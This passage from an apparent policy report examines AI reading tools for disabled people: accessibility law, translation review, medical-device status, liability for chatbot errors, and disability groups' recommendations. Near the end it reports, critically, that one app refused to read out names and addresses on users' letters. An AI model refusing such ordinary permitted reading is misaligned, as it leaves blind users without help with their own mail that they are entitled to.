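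Even when the rule takes effect, it won't cover many of the letters that matter most. It exempts password-protected PDFs and similar files about one person's account, such as a benefits decision in an online account. The office must still provide an accessible version to a disabled person who needs one, but that person may first have to find out that the letter exists and ask for an accessible copy.

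### The European Accessibility Act

The European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025. It covers listed products and services, including phones, computers, e-readers, e-books, online shops, passenger transport and consumer banking. Very small service companies are exempt, and some contracts signed before that date can run unchanged until 2030. An older directive covers public bodies' websites and apps.

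The Act does more than the US rules for people who struggle with words. Banks must keep information about their consumer services at or below B2, the upper-intermediate level on the European scale for language learners. That rules out the hardest legal prose, though a B2 text is probably still too hard for many adults at or below Level 1 in the OECD survey. The Act doesn't require accessible paper letters from a benefits office or clear labels from a pharmacist. Nor does it set an accuracy standard for AI reading tools, so an app with properly labelled buttons could still read out the wrong dose.

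### Human review of translated health documents

According to the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, health providers covered by one rule must have a qualified human translator check machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights or benefits, when accuracy is essential, or when the original contains complex or technical language. Most discharge letters would meet at least one of these conditions.

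The rule does not cover simplification. It protects people with limited English proficiency, and the proposed version defined machine translation as translation "between various languages", according to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*. A hospital that uses AI to translate a discharge letter into Spanish must have someone check it, but the rule doesn't require a check if the hospital uses AI to rewrite the letter in plain English. The software can drop a warning just as easily in either case. The health department justified the rule by the serious consequences of inaccurate translation, and the omissions in the German discharge letters suggest that the same reasoning applies to simplification.

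The rule also binds only the provider. A patient who photographs the English letter and asks a phone for Spanish has no reviewer.

### When a reading tool is a medical device

In both the United States and the European Union, whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on the purpose its maker claims for it. A general chatbot that can read any print, including a pill bottle's label, is normally not a device. An app that calculates a patient's dose or advises whether to take a tablet probably is. US law exempts some software that supports health professionals' medical decisions, but not software for patients.

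It is less clear whether tools sold specifically to blind people are medical devices. US regulations put "electronic vision aids", which turn images into sound or touch for medical purposes, in the lowest risk class and exempt them from review before sale. The EU definition of a medical device includes products that compensate for a disability. A camera sold as an aid for blindness may therefore be a medical device, while a chatbot that uses the same model to read the same label is not.

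Classifying a reading app as a medical device would not guarantee that it reads accurately. Makers of devices in the lowest class largely assess their own products. EU rules require an outside assessment for software that informs decisions about treatment, but makers can often avoid that category by describing their app as a general reading tool and telling users not to rely on it for medical decisions.

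### Who bears the loss when a chatbot is wrong

The reader usually bears the loss when a chatbot makes an error. If someone misses an appeal deadline because of a chatbot, the office that sent a correct letter has done nothing wrong, and a tribunal may not accept the excuse. The Australian fireworks company lost its chance to challenge the seizure even though it had acted before the deadline. In their terms, chatbot companies typically limit what they will pay and tell users to verify important answers. A reader could still sue, but would have to prove what the chatbot said, that relying on it was reasonable, and that the error caused the loss.

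The legal position changes when the sender supplies the tool. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay a passenger about C$812 after the chatbot on its website gave wrong information about bereavement fares. It rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A council or hospital that sends out its own AI version of a letter would have similar difficulty denying responsibility for its errors, though the outcome depends on the country and the kind of claim.

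| What happened | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The reader's chatbot misstates an accessible letter | The reader |
| The reader's chatbot misstates a letter the sender should have made accessible | The reader at first, with a possible claim against the sender |
| The sender's own AI version is wrong | The sender |

The second case is the hardest to win. A blind person might show that the office broke the law by sending only print, but still have to show that an accessible letter would have prevented the loss.

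A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product, so someone injured by a defective reading app could claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and covers injury, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so it would help a person who took a dangerous dose but not one who lost £1,820 in housing benefit.

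### What disability organisations recommend

For *Expert Insights on Inclusive Artificial Intelligence for People With Disabilities*, the American Foundation for the Blind asked 32 experts where AI was heading. The paper concludes that developers, the businesses that use AI, policymakers and disabled people share responsibility for the technology. This is a reasonable general principle, but the four groups have very different powers. For example, most users have no way to measure how often an app misreads a dose, but its developer does.

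The foundation's 2026 recommendations, in the report by Hanuschock and Silverman, are more specific and are mainly for developers. They include employing disabled people as designers and testers, adding sounds or vibrations that help a blind person aim the camera, and processing private material on the user's own device. Developers should also be honest about what a model can do, so that people don't rely on it too heavily for medical information, and should not censor descriptions without the user's consent. The last recommendation would apply to the diary-study app, which refused to read out names and addresses on some participants' letters.

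The recommendations include better accuracy but no maximum error rate, and they don't cover who should compensate a person harmed by an error. In a comment about automatic captions, one survey respondent went further and asked for accuracy tests with different speakers, published results and a ban on failing models until their makers improve them. A similar test for reading tools could use bottles, crumpled letters and badly lit photographs taken by blind people, and report wrong doses and missed exceptions separately from harmless mistakes.
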